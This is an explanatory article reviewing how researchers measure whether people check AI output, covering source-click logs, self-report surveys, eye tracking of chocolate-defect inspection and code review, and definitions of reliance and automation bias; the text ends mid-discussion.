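# Measuring how people check AI output

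## What counts as checking an AI's output?

Checking an AI's output, also called verification behavior, is anything a person does to find out whether the output is right before using it. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a block of code, a score for a job applicant, or an action that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) proposes to take. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can make errors in the same fluent prose as their correct answers, so catching the errors depends largely on whether the user looks closely. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction measure checking in several ways, from logs of clicked links to eye-tracking cameras. Because these methods capture different things, a finding that people "verified" an answer or "relied on" it can mean something different from one study to the next.

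### A question with three links

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot says yes, with a paragraph of explanation and three links, and the person uses the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included this question in an online experiment with 308 US adults, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The assistant, "Theta", was fictional. The researchers had prepared its replies in advance with commercial AI tools, so that each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and half of the eight answers had links.

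Their software logged whether participants opened a link, how many minutes they spent before moving on, and which answer they submitted. Participants also rated their confidence and the quality of Theta's justification, and could write a follow-up question. With more equipment, a researcher could also record participants' eye movements over the explanation, the other browser tabs they visited, or what they said aloud while deciding.

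Even so, readers can check an answer in their heads, which would leave little trace in the log. The wrong reply gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which is about half, so a reader could catch the error by dividing the two numbers, without opening anything. Three of the experiment's twelve wrong explanations, including this one, contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not, but link clicks and time spent did not differ significantly. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the questions themselves may account for part of the gap in agreement. But 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it was contradictory, which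 suggests that at least some of them had checked in their heads.

Whether the reader who does the division is checking depends on the definition. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines verification as checking a response against one or more other sources, which excludes that reader. The broader definition given at the start includes that reader, as well as someone who asks a second chatbot or asks the same chatbot whether it is sure. Asking the same chatbot is a weak check, but an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. Asking for a shorter version of the answer does not count, and neither does rejecting the answer out of a general dislike of AI.

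### From doubt to correction

In a completed check, a person doubts the output, decides to check it, puts effort into checking, finds any error, and acts on the finding. Studies often merge these five steps, although people can skip some or stop partway.

Doubt is hard to observe directly, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that came close. In it, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. After each question, they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who gave high ratings tended to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good answers from bad. However, participants gave the rating after making their decision, so someone who had already found a conflicting web page would naturally have rated the question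 as hard.

Whether people check seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, and 82 of them opened at least one non-AI page on every question while 63 never opened any. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Participants opened non-AI pages somewhat more often when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, but many apparently checked, or didn't, out of habit, at least over a session of about twenty minutes.

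Effort is a separate matter, since a person can open one page or ten. In the same experiment, the number of non-AI pages people visited did not predict accuracy. For example, one question was which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list of megadiverse countries also placed Venezuela above Colombia. Someone who consulted that list would have made an honest effort to check and become more certain of the wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues could not tell what people read on the pages they visited, because the extension recorded only which tab was active.

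An attempt to check can fail to find the error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a link under a wrong answer in 154 cases, and submitted the right answer in only 37.0% of them. The figure was 24.2% when they opened no links, but participants chose whether to click, so the difference may reflect who clicks as well as the effect of clicking. The log also doesn't show whether participants overlooked the error or saw the conflict and sided with Theta anyway. A record of the whole interaction can reveal a little more. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) injected plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies and logged 77 people working with it. One pattern that marked the heavy overreliers was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it.

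Some people correct an AI's output without having found the error, or at least without being able to name it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people, nearly all of them raised in Germany or Austria, to review the scores that a simulated hiring algorithm had given to job applicants. In one version, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants who saw the biased scores changed them more (11.82 against 9.45 on the study's measure of total correction), but about 60% of them did not report the bias when the researchers asked about it directly. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern. Researchers who measured only the corrections would have concluded that these participants had found the bias, while a questionnaire alone would not have shown that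 they had changed any scores.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is the behavior of acting on its output. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) defines trust as the belief that a system will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition Lee and See gave in 2004 for automation in general. A person can rely on a tool they distrust, for example when they have no time to do the work without it.

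Reliance is appropriate when a person uses the output where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting right output is underreliance. For example, submitting "yes" to the Brazil question would be overreliance if Theta had wrongly said "yes", and underreliance if Theta had correctly said "no". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites a stricter definition by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires that the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on that difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a system that happens never to fail is complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately. Researchers have turned these ideas into several competing formulas.

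Automation bias is an older term, from studies of aviation and healthcare. Mosier and colleagues, quoted by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Overreliance describes an outcome, and automation bias offers a reason for it: people stop looking for other evidence. A count of accepted errors does not by itself measure automation bias, because people can also accept a wrong answer after looking, as the reader misled by Wikipedia about Venezuela did.

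### What existing studies measure

In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues examined how far the existing evidence separates skepticism, verification (which a person may attempt without success) and reliance. They focused on AI advisors that organizations offer to their customers, patients or staff, such as an airline's service chatbot, and on these systems' "hallucinations", meaning plausible statements that the systems' sources do not support. Nearly every study they reviewed included some measure of reliance, but skepticism and verification were more often the target of an intervention than something the researchers measured.

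The review's table of 18 studies supports this. It lists all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. Ten examine reliance alone, and none covers all three. These counts may be too high. One of the two studies listed under skepticism, an experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues, has as its listed outcomes disagreement with the AI and the accuracy of the decision, both of which come after a person has doubted the output or failed to. The 18 studies come mostly from neighboring settings such as search and quiz tasks, because direct studies of organizations' own advisors remain rare, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

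The gap makes it difficult to learn from interventions that fail. If a warning label doesn't change people's decisions, they may never have doubted the answer, may have doubted it without bothering to check, or may have checked and missed the error. Each problem would need a different remedy. One experiment in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, gives some indication of where the process failed. A message about the unreliability of AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. If the experiment had measured only that influence, the message would have appeared to have no effect.

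### The trouble with the final decision

The final decision is easy to record, and 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report its accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure of checking, because a person can be right without having checked anything. In the Theta experiment, for example, each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers each, and Theta was right on four. A participant would score four by always agreeing with Theta or by always disagreeing, and would average four by tossing a coin.

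Kim and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advice, which distinguishes the first two of these people but does not rule out luck or show who already knew the answer. To limit prior knowledge, the researchers tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Outside the laboratory, nobody selects the questions. Correct answers also become weaker evidence of checking as the AI improves, because a person who copies every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time without checking.

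A common remedy is to ask for two decisions. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. The first answer shows when the person and the AI were both right from the start, in which case the advice may have changed nothing. However, this procedure measures the influence of the advice, not whether people checked it. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one counts as relying correctly, whether they consulted three sources or just liked the confident tone. The procedure also makes people think about the question before they see the AI's answer, which ordinary chatbot users don't have to do.

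### Ways of observing the other steps

Researchers can learn little from the final decision about how people checked the output, so they also collect data on what happens before the decision or on what people do with the output afterward. Six types of measures recur in this work, and each captures only part of the process.

| Measure | Step it mainly observes | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
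| Source clicks | The decision to check | People may open a page without reading it, or check by a route the log does not cover |
| Reading time and gaze | The effort spent | A long look can come from confusion or distraction as well as from scrutiny |
| Planted errors, which researchers insert on purpose | Finding the error | Errors that are unusually frequent or obvious can make people look better at catching them than they are in daily use |
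| Code telemetry, the automatic record of which suggestions programmers accept or edit | Acting on the output | A programmer may accept code first and test it later, or edit it only for style |
| Approvals of an agent's proposed actions, and their speed | Acting on the output | A quick approval may follow from familiarity with a harmless command, and a slow one from a coffee break |
| Verbal reports, in surveys or aloud during the task | Doubt, and the reasons for checking | People may describe habits they do not keep, and speaking aloud may alter what they do |

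A small choice about what to log can change how much checking a measure misses. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot supplied links with its answers, and a web search button sat below them. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from the chatbot's links. If the researchers had counted only clicks on those links, as many products' logs would, they would have concluded that almost nobody checked.

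Self-reports and logs of checking can give different results. Pyae surveyed 153 chatbot users, of whom 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and found practically no correlation between this claim and their trust in chatbots (r = .01, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In Yazan and colleagues' logs, however, people who trusted chatbots more were clearly less likely to open a non-AI page. The samples differ, as most of Pyae's respondents were students, largely in computing and engineering, and the survey measured trust and checking with only one question each. Its null result is also somewhat fragile, since excluding five people who gave every item the same rating changed the correlation to −.12, which was still not significant. The logged result deserves more weight as evidence of what people actually do, but most people who began that study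 quit when they learned that they had to install the tracking extension, and those who stayed may check differently from those who left.

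## How often do people open the sources behind an AI answer?

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer, if one counts answer by answer. In 2024 Google began to place AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, with links to the pages they cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, who clicked a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults from May 2025, in which 75% of those who answered a question about checking said that they did it at least sometimes. Some of them may have overstated how often they check, but the two figures also differ because Pew counted page visits and the survey counted people.

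### One percent of visits

Pew inferred clicks from its panelists' browsing records, which came from an app they had installed that logged the address and time of every page they visited. In April, the researchers reran the panelists' Google searches, saved the results, and noted up to three sources from each AI summary. If the next page a person had visited after a search matched one of those sources, the researchers counted a click on the summary.

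This method can miss clicks. Google may have shown a different summary in March than in April, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, so a click on a fourth would not have counted. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew team's fuller account, notes that a phone may display no sources until the user taps to see more. The method can also overcount, because a click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted toward the summary. These errors could be large relative to such a small number, but source clicks would still be uncommon unless the errors were enormous.

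The 1% looks less alarming given that people clicked a search result in only 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary. Many searches don't need a click, since someone who wants a shop's opening hours can often read them on the results page. When there was a summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits. Some of them may have been checking the summary against another page, but the browsing record doesn't show which people did that and which skipped the summary.

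Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce a summary, which could explain part of the drop from 15% to 8%. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for the wording of the search and each panelist's general tendency to click, and the difference remained. But the spread between panelists (one standard deviation) was more than twice as large as the difference associated with a summary, so a rate per visit mixes people who click often with people who hardly ever do.

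Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered a field experiment that could establish whether the summaries cause people to click less, which the Pew data can't. Their browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group of users and left them in place for others. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a sample of 1,065 desktop Chrome users. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers report that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%.

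AI summaries would reduce clicks even if everyone who wanted to check an answer still did so. People often have to open a result to get an answer when there is no summary, but when there is one, they need to open a page only to check the answer or read more. A drop in clicks therefore shouldn't be treated as an equal drop in checking.

### What a log leaves out

A browsing panel can follow people from site to site, but it captures little of what they do on each page. A company's server logs record more of that detail, but only for its own site. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. The logs cover 258,935 queries and 432,059 interactions from opted-in users between February and August 2025. If a user copied a claim into a search engine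 in another tab, Asta's logs would not show it.

Even within one product, the result depends on which clicks the researchers count. One of Asta's two tools writes a report with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper, so a user can compare the claim with them without leaving the report. But Haddad and colleagues' main measure, the click-through rate, is the share of reports from which the user followed at least one link to a paper's own page. A user who opened ten excerpt cards but followed no links would not count as clicking through.

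They did record the cards separately, and users opened them at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first. In Asta's other tool, which lists papers with a short summary of each, link clicks fell by 24% over the same span. Haddad and colleagues suggest that users of the report tool had learned they could verify claims, while users of the list had found the summaries sufficient. The increase in the report tool may also be partly due to people who like opening citations being more likely to come back. Only about 40% of users made a second query, so this could have raised the later rate if the first-query figure includes people who never returned.

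Researchers also have to decide when a session ends. Haddad and colleagues ended a session after 45 minutes without activity. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025), a paper on another literature search tool, uses 30 minutes. Pew ended a browsing session once the person had left the browser for five seconds. These choices matter because people sometimes check late. About half the users of Asta's report tool returned to an earlier report, typically four to six hours after first seeing it. If they opened a citation on the second visit, a count of "sessions with a source click" would still record the first session as unchecked.

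People are hard to count when they use more than one device. The ORKG ASK team told users apart by browser fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its technical characteristics. Someone who reads an answer on a phone and later opens the source on a laptop would probably appear as two people, only one of whom opened it.

### Per answer, per person or per citation

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the denominator matters. In March 2024, the researchers recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, assigned at random. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to random pages from the results for other participants' questions. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it displayed the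 web address. The researchers counted a hover as a check.

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one (42.1%). The rate per citation is lower than both. The answers contained about 6,000 citations in total, since 96 people saw one per answer and 101 saw five, so the rate would be about 3% if people hovered over only one citation each time they checked. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that checking was very rare or that it was fairly common.

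Rates per person also rise with the length of a study, since each new answer gives participants another chance to check at least once. Rates per citation tend to fall when a system cites more sources. The participants who saw five citations were significantly more likely to check than those who saw one. That could be because more sources make people more curious, but a cursor is also more likely to land on a citation by accident when there are five in a row.

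Page layout also affects how often people open sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people in the US to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that cited its sources. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four layouts for the sources. The table gives averages per person, and the two rates come from dividing the paper's group averages.

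| Where the source details appeared | Hovers over citations and source cards | Sources opened | Sources opened per answer | Sources opened per 100 citations shown | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 23.7 | 4.5 | 0.93 | 17 | 5.4 |
| In a card that popped up on hover | 22.8 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.4 |
| In a list below each answer | 36.1 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 9 | 5.5 |
| In a sidebar next to the text | 41.1 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 10 | 5.5 |

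The sidebar group hovered over sources the most, while the group whose source details were behind a button opened the most sources. Neither ranking shows which group checked most diligently. Cards in a sidebar or a list take up much of the screen, so the cursor is likely to cross some of them by accident. People whose source details were hidden had to click to see what others could see at a glance or by hovering.

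In all four groups, the average number of citations in an essay was higher than the average number of sources opened. People may have relied on the title and short excerpt in each card, which is a shallow form of checking. The study also encouraged source use. Participants had to watch a video on how to access and verify sources, exchange at least four messages with the chatbot, and cite at least four sources. About 61% stopped after the fourth message, which suggests that many did little more than the task required. Random assignment makes the comparison between layouts fairly trustworthy, but the results are weak evidence of how many sources people open when nobody requires them to use any.

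The denominator also affects the paper's reading times. He and Liu report an average of 11.7 seconds per opening in the list group and 7.0 seconds in the pop-up group, and suggest that hovering may fragment people's attention. However, dividing each group's total reading time by the number of sources it opened gives between 18 and 19 seconds for both. The reported averages probably count people who opened nothing as zeros. If so, the gap reflects how many people opened a source at all, and those who did kept it open for about as long in either layout.

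In a small study of commercial chatbots, people hovered over and clicked on sources at low rates, even though they had been told to judge whether the answers were accurate. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports on 12 undergraduates who used nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in versions from around July 2025. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks.

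The paper's main text does not specify whether those are percentages of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking 12% of references would mean opening about one per answer, while clicking in 12% of answers would mean opening a reference in about one answer in eight. Twelve students are also too few to rank nine platforms, since one keen student could move a platform's rate by several points. Two of the platforms did not show previews on hover, so people had less reason to hover over their references. The finding that source use was low on every platform is more believable than any single percentage, because the students were told to judge accuracy, which should have raised the rates.

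### What people say they do

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people chosen to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Respondents wrote in their own words whether they check AI output and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 669 (75%) described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they "always" check. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

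Only 226 people (25%) mentioned comparing the output with other sources. These sources included search engines, other websites, the links in the AI's answer and, for a few people, a second AI tool. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Others read the output over for relevance, grammar or tone. Nobody had to name a method, so the 25% probably leaves out some people who do compare sources. It is still closer than the 75% to what a log of clicks measures.

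Surveys that word the question differently get different results. AIDAQ's *Internet search is changing* reports a German survey in which 57% of respondents said they verify the results of AI chats, and 42% said they had already received wrong answers.

Some researchers ask people whether they would verify an AI answer, instead of whether they usually do. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge examples whose features the researchers vary at random. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, they showed 1,417 German participants AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked whether they would verify them. The answers differed in topic, accuracy, the sources cited, if any, and whether they included a reminder to verify.

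Neither the reminders nor the cited sources significantly increased how often participants chose to verify, compared with answers without them, and highly credible sources reduced it. Participants chose to verify more often when they already doubted the answer. The random variation makes this good evidence about what affects people's stated intentions, at least for political questions. It doesn't show how many participants would have opened a page, because saying you would verify takes no effort. The finding about doubt also fits poorly with the browser-extension experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which many people seemed to check or not check out of habit.

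### How much of the gap is over-reporting?

Kelley and colleagues' 75% is a share of people, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so the difference between them does not measure over-reporting. Someone who opens a source once in a hundred visits can truthfully say that they sometimes check.

Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people clicked a source at least once during the month. About 58% of the 900 panelists, or 522 people, ran at least one search that produced an AI summary. They ran 12,593 such searches, an average of about 24 each. If everyone had the same 1% chance of clicking a source each time, about 21% would have done so at least once. The real share is probably lower, because some people click far more readily than others and some search far more, so fewer people account for the clicks. Even so, the share of people who clicked could be somewhere in the teens, compared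 with 1% of visits.

The survey and the click data also measure different activities. Kelley and colleagues' respondents could count a Google search, a question to a colleague or a careful second reading as checking, but none of these would be recorded as a click on a cited source. When Yazan and colleagues logged visits to any page outside the chatbot, 136 of 199 people (68%) opened at least one during the experiment, which is not far from what people claim in the survey. Those participants knew that an extension was tracking them and had only six questions to answer, so they may have checked more than usual.

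The kind of task also differs. Pew's 1% covers every search that produced a summary, however trivial. Survey respondents were thinking about generative AI in general, and several said that they check work for clients but don't bother when they use AI for entertainment. People who are asked about their habits may recall the occasions that mattered and forget the rest. The date explains little of this gap, since Pew collected its US data in March 2025 and the US survey followed in May.

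Some over-reporting is still likely. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking right after asking how often AI makes mistakes and going through a list of five kinds of mistake, so people may have felt they should say yes. The people who say they always check are the hardest to believe. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked at least once did so for an average of only 2.3 of their ten answers, although they were asking whatever came to mind and often had nothing at stake.

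None of these studies compared what people said they did with logs of what they did on the same answers, so none measured over-reporting directly. Without that comparison, we can say only that differences in unit, activity and task account for a large part of the gap, and that the survey figures are probably somewhat too high as well.

### What a click can mean

Researchers disagree about whether a click on a source is a good sign for the AI. Haddad and colleagues treat a click through to a paper as a success, because users who clicked were more likely to return to Asta. Ding and colleagues expected checking to be a sign of distrust, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. Both may be right in their own settings. A scientist looking for papers clicks because the tool has found something worth reading, whereas someone who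 has asked how far away the moon is has little reason to open a citation except to check the answer.

The trust ratings in Ding and colleagues' study fit their theory, though other explanations remain. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. However, they rated each answer after they had been able to hover over the citations, so either they checked because they were doubtful or they became doubtful because of what they saw. Nearly half the people with citations had random ones, and an irrelevant web address is a good reason to lose confidence. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73).

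People can check an answer without opening its sources. One respondent in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they might not double-check when they know enough about a subject to judge the answer themselves. A click log would not record that judgment, or a check made by asking an expert, comparing two chatbots' answers, or using a search engine on another device.

A click also doesn't show that someone checked the answer. People may open a source out of interest, to find something to cite, or by accident. He and Liu call each opening a "reading session", but their count of reading sessions matches their count of clicks almost exactly, so a session means that a page was open, not necessarily that anyone read it. Hovers are even weaker evidence of checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering revealed only a web address, which might show that a source was irrelevant but could not show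 whether it supported the answer.

Sometimes a person can't check the answer against the linked page, however carefully they read it. When Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references from the nine chatbots, they needed a scoring rule for references that did not exist or led to dead links. A person who clicks one of those and gives up appears in the log as having opened the source.

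## What do reading time and eye movements reveal?

Reading time and eye movements show what a person looked at and for how long, which a record of clicks can't show. They are most useful as evidence that someone did not check, for example when the person's eyes never reached the sentence with the error. A long look is weaker evidence that someone was checking, because people also linger over text that confuses them or that they like.

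### How eye tracking works

An eye tracker is a camera, often mounted below a screen, that films a person's eyes and estimates where on the screen they are looking. The software has to be calibrated to each person, so a session begins with the person looking at a series of dots in known positions. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tracked 60 people as they looked for defects in images of chocolate bars with help from a simulated AI. Participants rested their chins on a support and calibrated with nine dots. Before every image, they looked at another dot to check the tracker's accuracy, and they recalibrated if it had declined.

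Even when well calibrated, the eye tracker was accurate only to within half a degree of visual angle, or about 8 millimeters on the screen at the participants' viewing distance. The defects were slightly smaller than that, so the researchers counted any look inside a square more than four times as wide as the defect, which also covered parts of the neighboring bars. A smaller square would have excluded some real looks at the defect, and a larger one would have included more looks at its neighbors.

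The tracker in this experiment recorded 1,000 eye positions a second, though others record only 60. Software then sorts the positions into fixations, which are pauses on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Researchers have to decide how long a pause must last to count. Two studies of programmers, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), counted only pauses longer than 200 milliseconds. *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) discarded fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds or longer than 1.5 seconds. A 150-millisecond pause on a date would count in Shi and colleagues' data but not in the programming studies, so totals from different studies are hard to compare.

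Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest and add up how long people fixate on each, a measure called total fixation duration or dwell time. Shi and colleagues asked 40 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with a mock AI fact-checker. They marked six areas: the claim, the names of the news sources, the sources' reputations, the headlines, each article's stance on the claim, and the AI's prediction of whether the claim was correct. Participants looked longest at the headlines and much less at the prediction, and they spent more time reading the linked articles than using the fact-checker.

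Five headlines take longer to read than one prediction, so the difference in viewing time may not reflect healthy skepticism toward the AI. The researchers also asked participants how correct they thought each claim was, before and after using the tool, but left those answers out of their analysis. The viewing times alone can't show whether people who read more judged the claims better.

Researchers can correct for the amount of text by dividing the time by the number of words or lines. Khojah and colleagues' figures imply that programmers looked at a six-line segment for about 15 seconds (2.5 seconds per line) and a 25-line segment for about 25 seconds (one second per line). But the six lines contained nested conditions, and dividing by length does not adjust for difficulty. A better method, which Khojah and colleagues used, is to show the same text to different people under different conditions.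 When every answer is different, as in ordinary chatbot use, researchers can at least record how far a person got as a share of the answer's length.

Checking often involves comparing two things, so researchers also count transitions, which are movements of the gaze from one area to another. Khojah and colleagues showed participants code alongside the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 said they used the prompt in their review. Some treated the prompt as a requirement that the code had to meet, and looked back and forth between the two. Others treated it as documentation, and tended to read it once before moving on to the code.

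A person who compares an answer with its source should look back and forth between them repeatedly, however long they spend reading, but someone struggling to understand either one might do the same. Tang and colleagues found that programmers often switched between code and the comments used as prompts for it. Several said they were looking for mismatches, but one complained that switching between instructions and code was "annoying and challenging".

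### Looking without noticing

Eye-tracking researchers assume that people are processing whatever they are looking at, which psychologists call the eye-mind assumption. It is reasonable for most reading, since people can't make out small print without looking at it. However, people's eyes can move down a paragraph while they think about something else, and people can also think about something after they look away from it. For example, the reader who caught the false claim about Brazil's population could have done the division while looking out of the window.

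Müller and colleagues' chocolate experiments suggest how often people look at an error without reporting it. In each of two experiments, 30 people saw images of a tray of 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one was defective. Before each image, a message gave the AI's verdict. In half of the AI-assisted trials, the AI also explained its "faulty" verdicts by drawing a red box around the supposed defect. In 10% of trials, the AI called a defective tray okay, so no box appeared even in the half with explanations. The table shows how people handled these missed defects. Its reporting rates are 100 minus the paper's error rates.

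| Experiment | What the AI could provide | Trials in which people looked at the missed defect | Trials in which people reported a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (six types of defect) | Verdict only | 84% | 77% |
| 1 (six types of defect) | Verdict and boxes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 (only fractures, the hardest type) | Verdict only | 69% | 57% |
| 2 (only fractures, the hardest type) | Verdict and boxes | 68% | 49% |

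People looked at the defect more often than they reported one in every case. In the last row the gap is 19 percentage points, which means that they failed to report at least a quarter of the defects they had looked at. The true share could be higher, because anyone who pressed "faulty" without having looked at the defect would make the gap smaller. (The reporting rates for an AI with and without boxes did not differ significantly in either experiment.)

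Participants may have looked straight at the defect without seeing it, as operators in some process-control studies did with readings that contradicted their automated aid. They may have seen it and judged it harmless, although Müller and colleagues think this was rare, since any irregularity in these trays was a defect. Or their eyes may have landed inside the square by chance on the way to somewhere else. The researchers also tracked how often people looked at an equivalent spot in trays without a defect, to help estimate how often that happened.

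Participants' decisions in the second experiment showed that they failed to report about half of the defects, but not that some who missed a defect had looked in the right place. The researchers would have concluded from gaze data alone that participants had inspected more than two thirds of the defects they missed. People who never looked at a defect need a reason to search further, but better searching won't help those who looked and didn't notice it.

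These percentages come from a laboratory task in which two thirds of the trays contained a defect and the AI was right only 70% of the time. Participants therefore had far more reason to keep looking than a factory inspector with a reliable system would have.

### When the total time hides a change

Müller and colleagues also included trials in which the AI correctly called a tray faulty but drew its box around an intact bar. They compared these with matching trials in which the AI gave only its verdict. People took about the same time to decide in both cases (1.7 seconds with the misplaced box and 1.6 without it in the first experiment, 2.9 and 3.1 in the second). A researcher who recorded only decision times would have concluded that the misplaced boxes made no difference.

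But participants made many more mistakes when the box was misplaced. The share of trays they wrongly passed rose from 17% to 27% in the first experiment and from 29% to 54% in the second. Their eye movements help explain why. They spent part of their time inspecting the box and less time searching the rest of the tray (0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 in the first experiment, and 1.6 instead of 2.6 in the second). So they looked at the real defect less often, in 54% of trials instead of 75% in the second experiment. Many seem to have found nothing wrong inside the box, concluded that the AI had made a mistake, and stopped searching.

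This suggests that people who have an explanation to check may check it instead of the output. Someone would be doing something similar if they opened the source behind one sentence of a chatbot's answer, found it irrelevant, and dismissed the whole answer. But the experiment compared two kinds of AI assistance, both of which included the AI's verdict, so it doesn't show how participants would have divided their time without AI.

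Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes reduced the average time per tray from 3.4 seconds to 2.2 and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. When the box was in the right place, people found the defect quickly and almost always reported it. If the researchers had treated longer viewing as better checking, they would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order.

### Longer looks at code labeled as AI-generated

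Khojah and colleagues wanted to know whether programmers review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners, who had an average of seven years' experience, from 20 organizations in two European countries. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines and presented as pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague has to review before they become part of a project). Participants had up to ten minutes per file and could approve it, comment on it or request changes.

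Humans wrote all of the code, which the researchers took from versions of two open-source projects that predate GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers inserted some faults and labeled certain segments as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool. Each participant saw two files with labels and two without, and the researchers rotated the labels so that every segment was labeled for only some participants. Differences in the code itself therefore can't explain the results.

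Reviewers looked longer at code with the label. They spent about 5 seconds more (33%) on the six-line segment and about 15 seconds more (60%) on the 25-line segment, but the difference was negligible on the shortest segments. The 60% increase was the largest among seven segments and isn't typical, and the estimates for single segments are imprecise because people read at very different speeds.

The average length of saccades did not change. Khojah and colleagues use saccade length as a measure of thoroughness because short saccades usually go with close, line-by-line reading and long ones with skimming. They conclude that reviewers spent more time on labeled code but did not examine it more closely.

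I would put the conclusion more cautiously, and the data allow it.

A reviewer who reads a segment twice looks at it for twice as long, but their eye jumps (saccades) are the same length both times. Longer viewing with unchanged saccade length is therefore consistent with rereading, which can be a form of more careful review.

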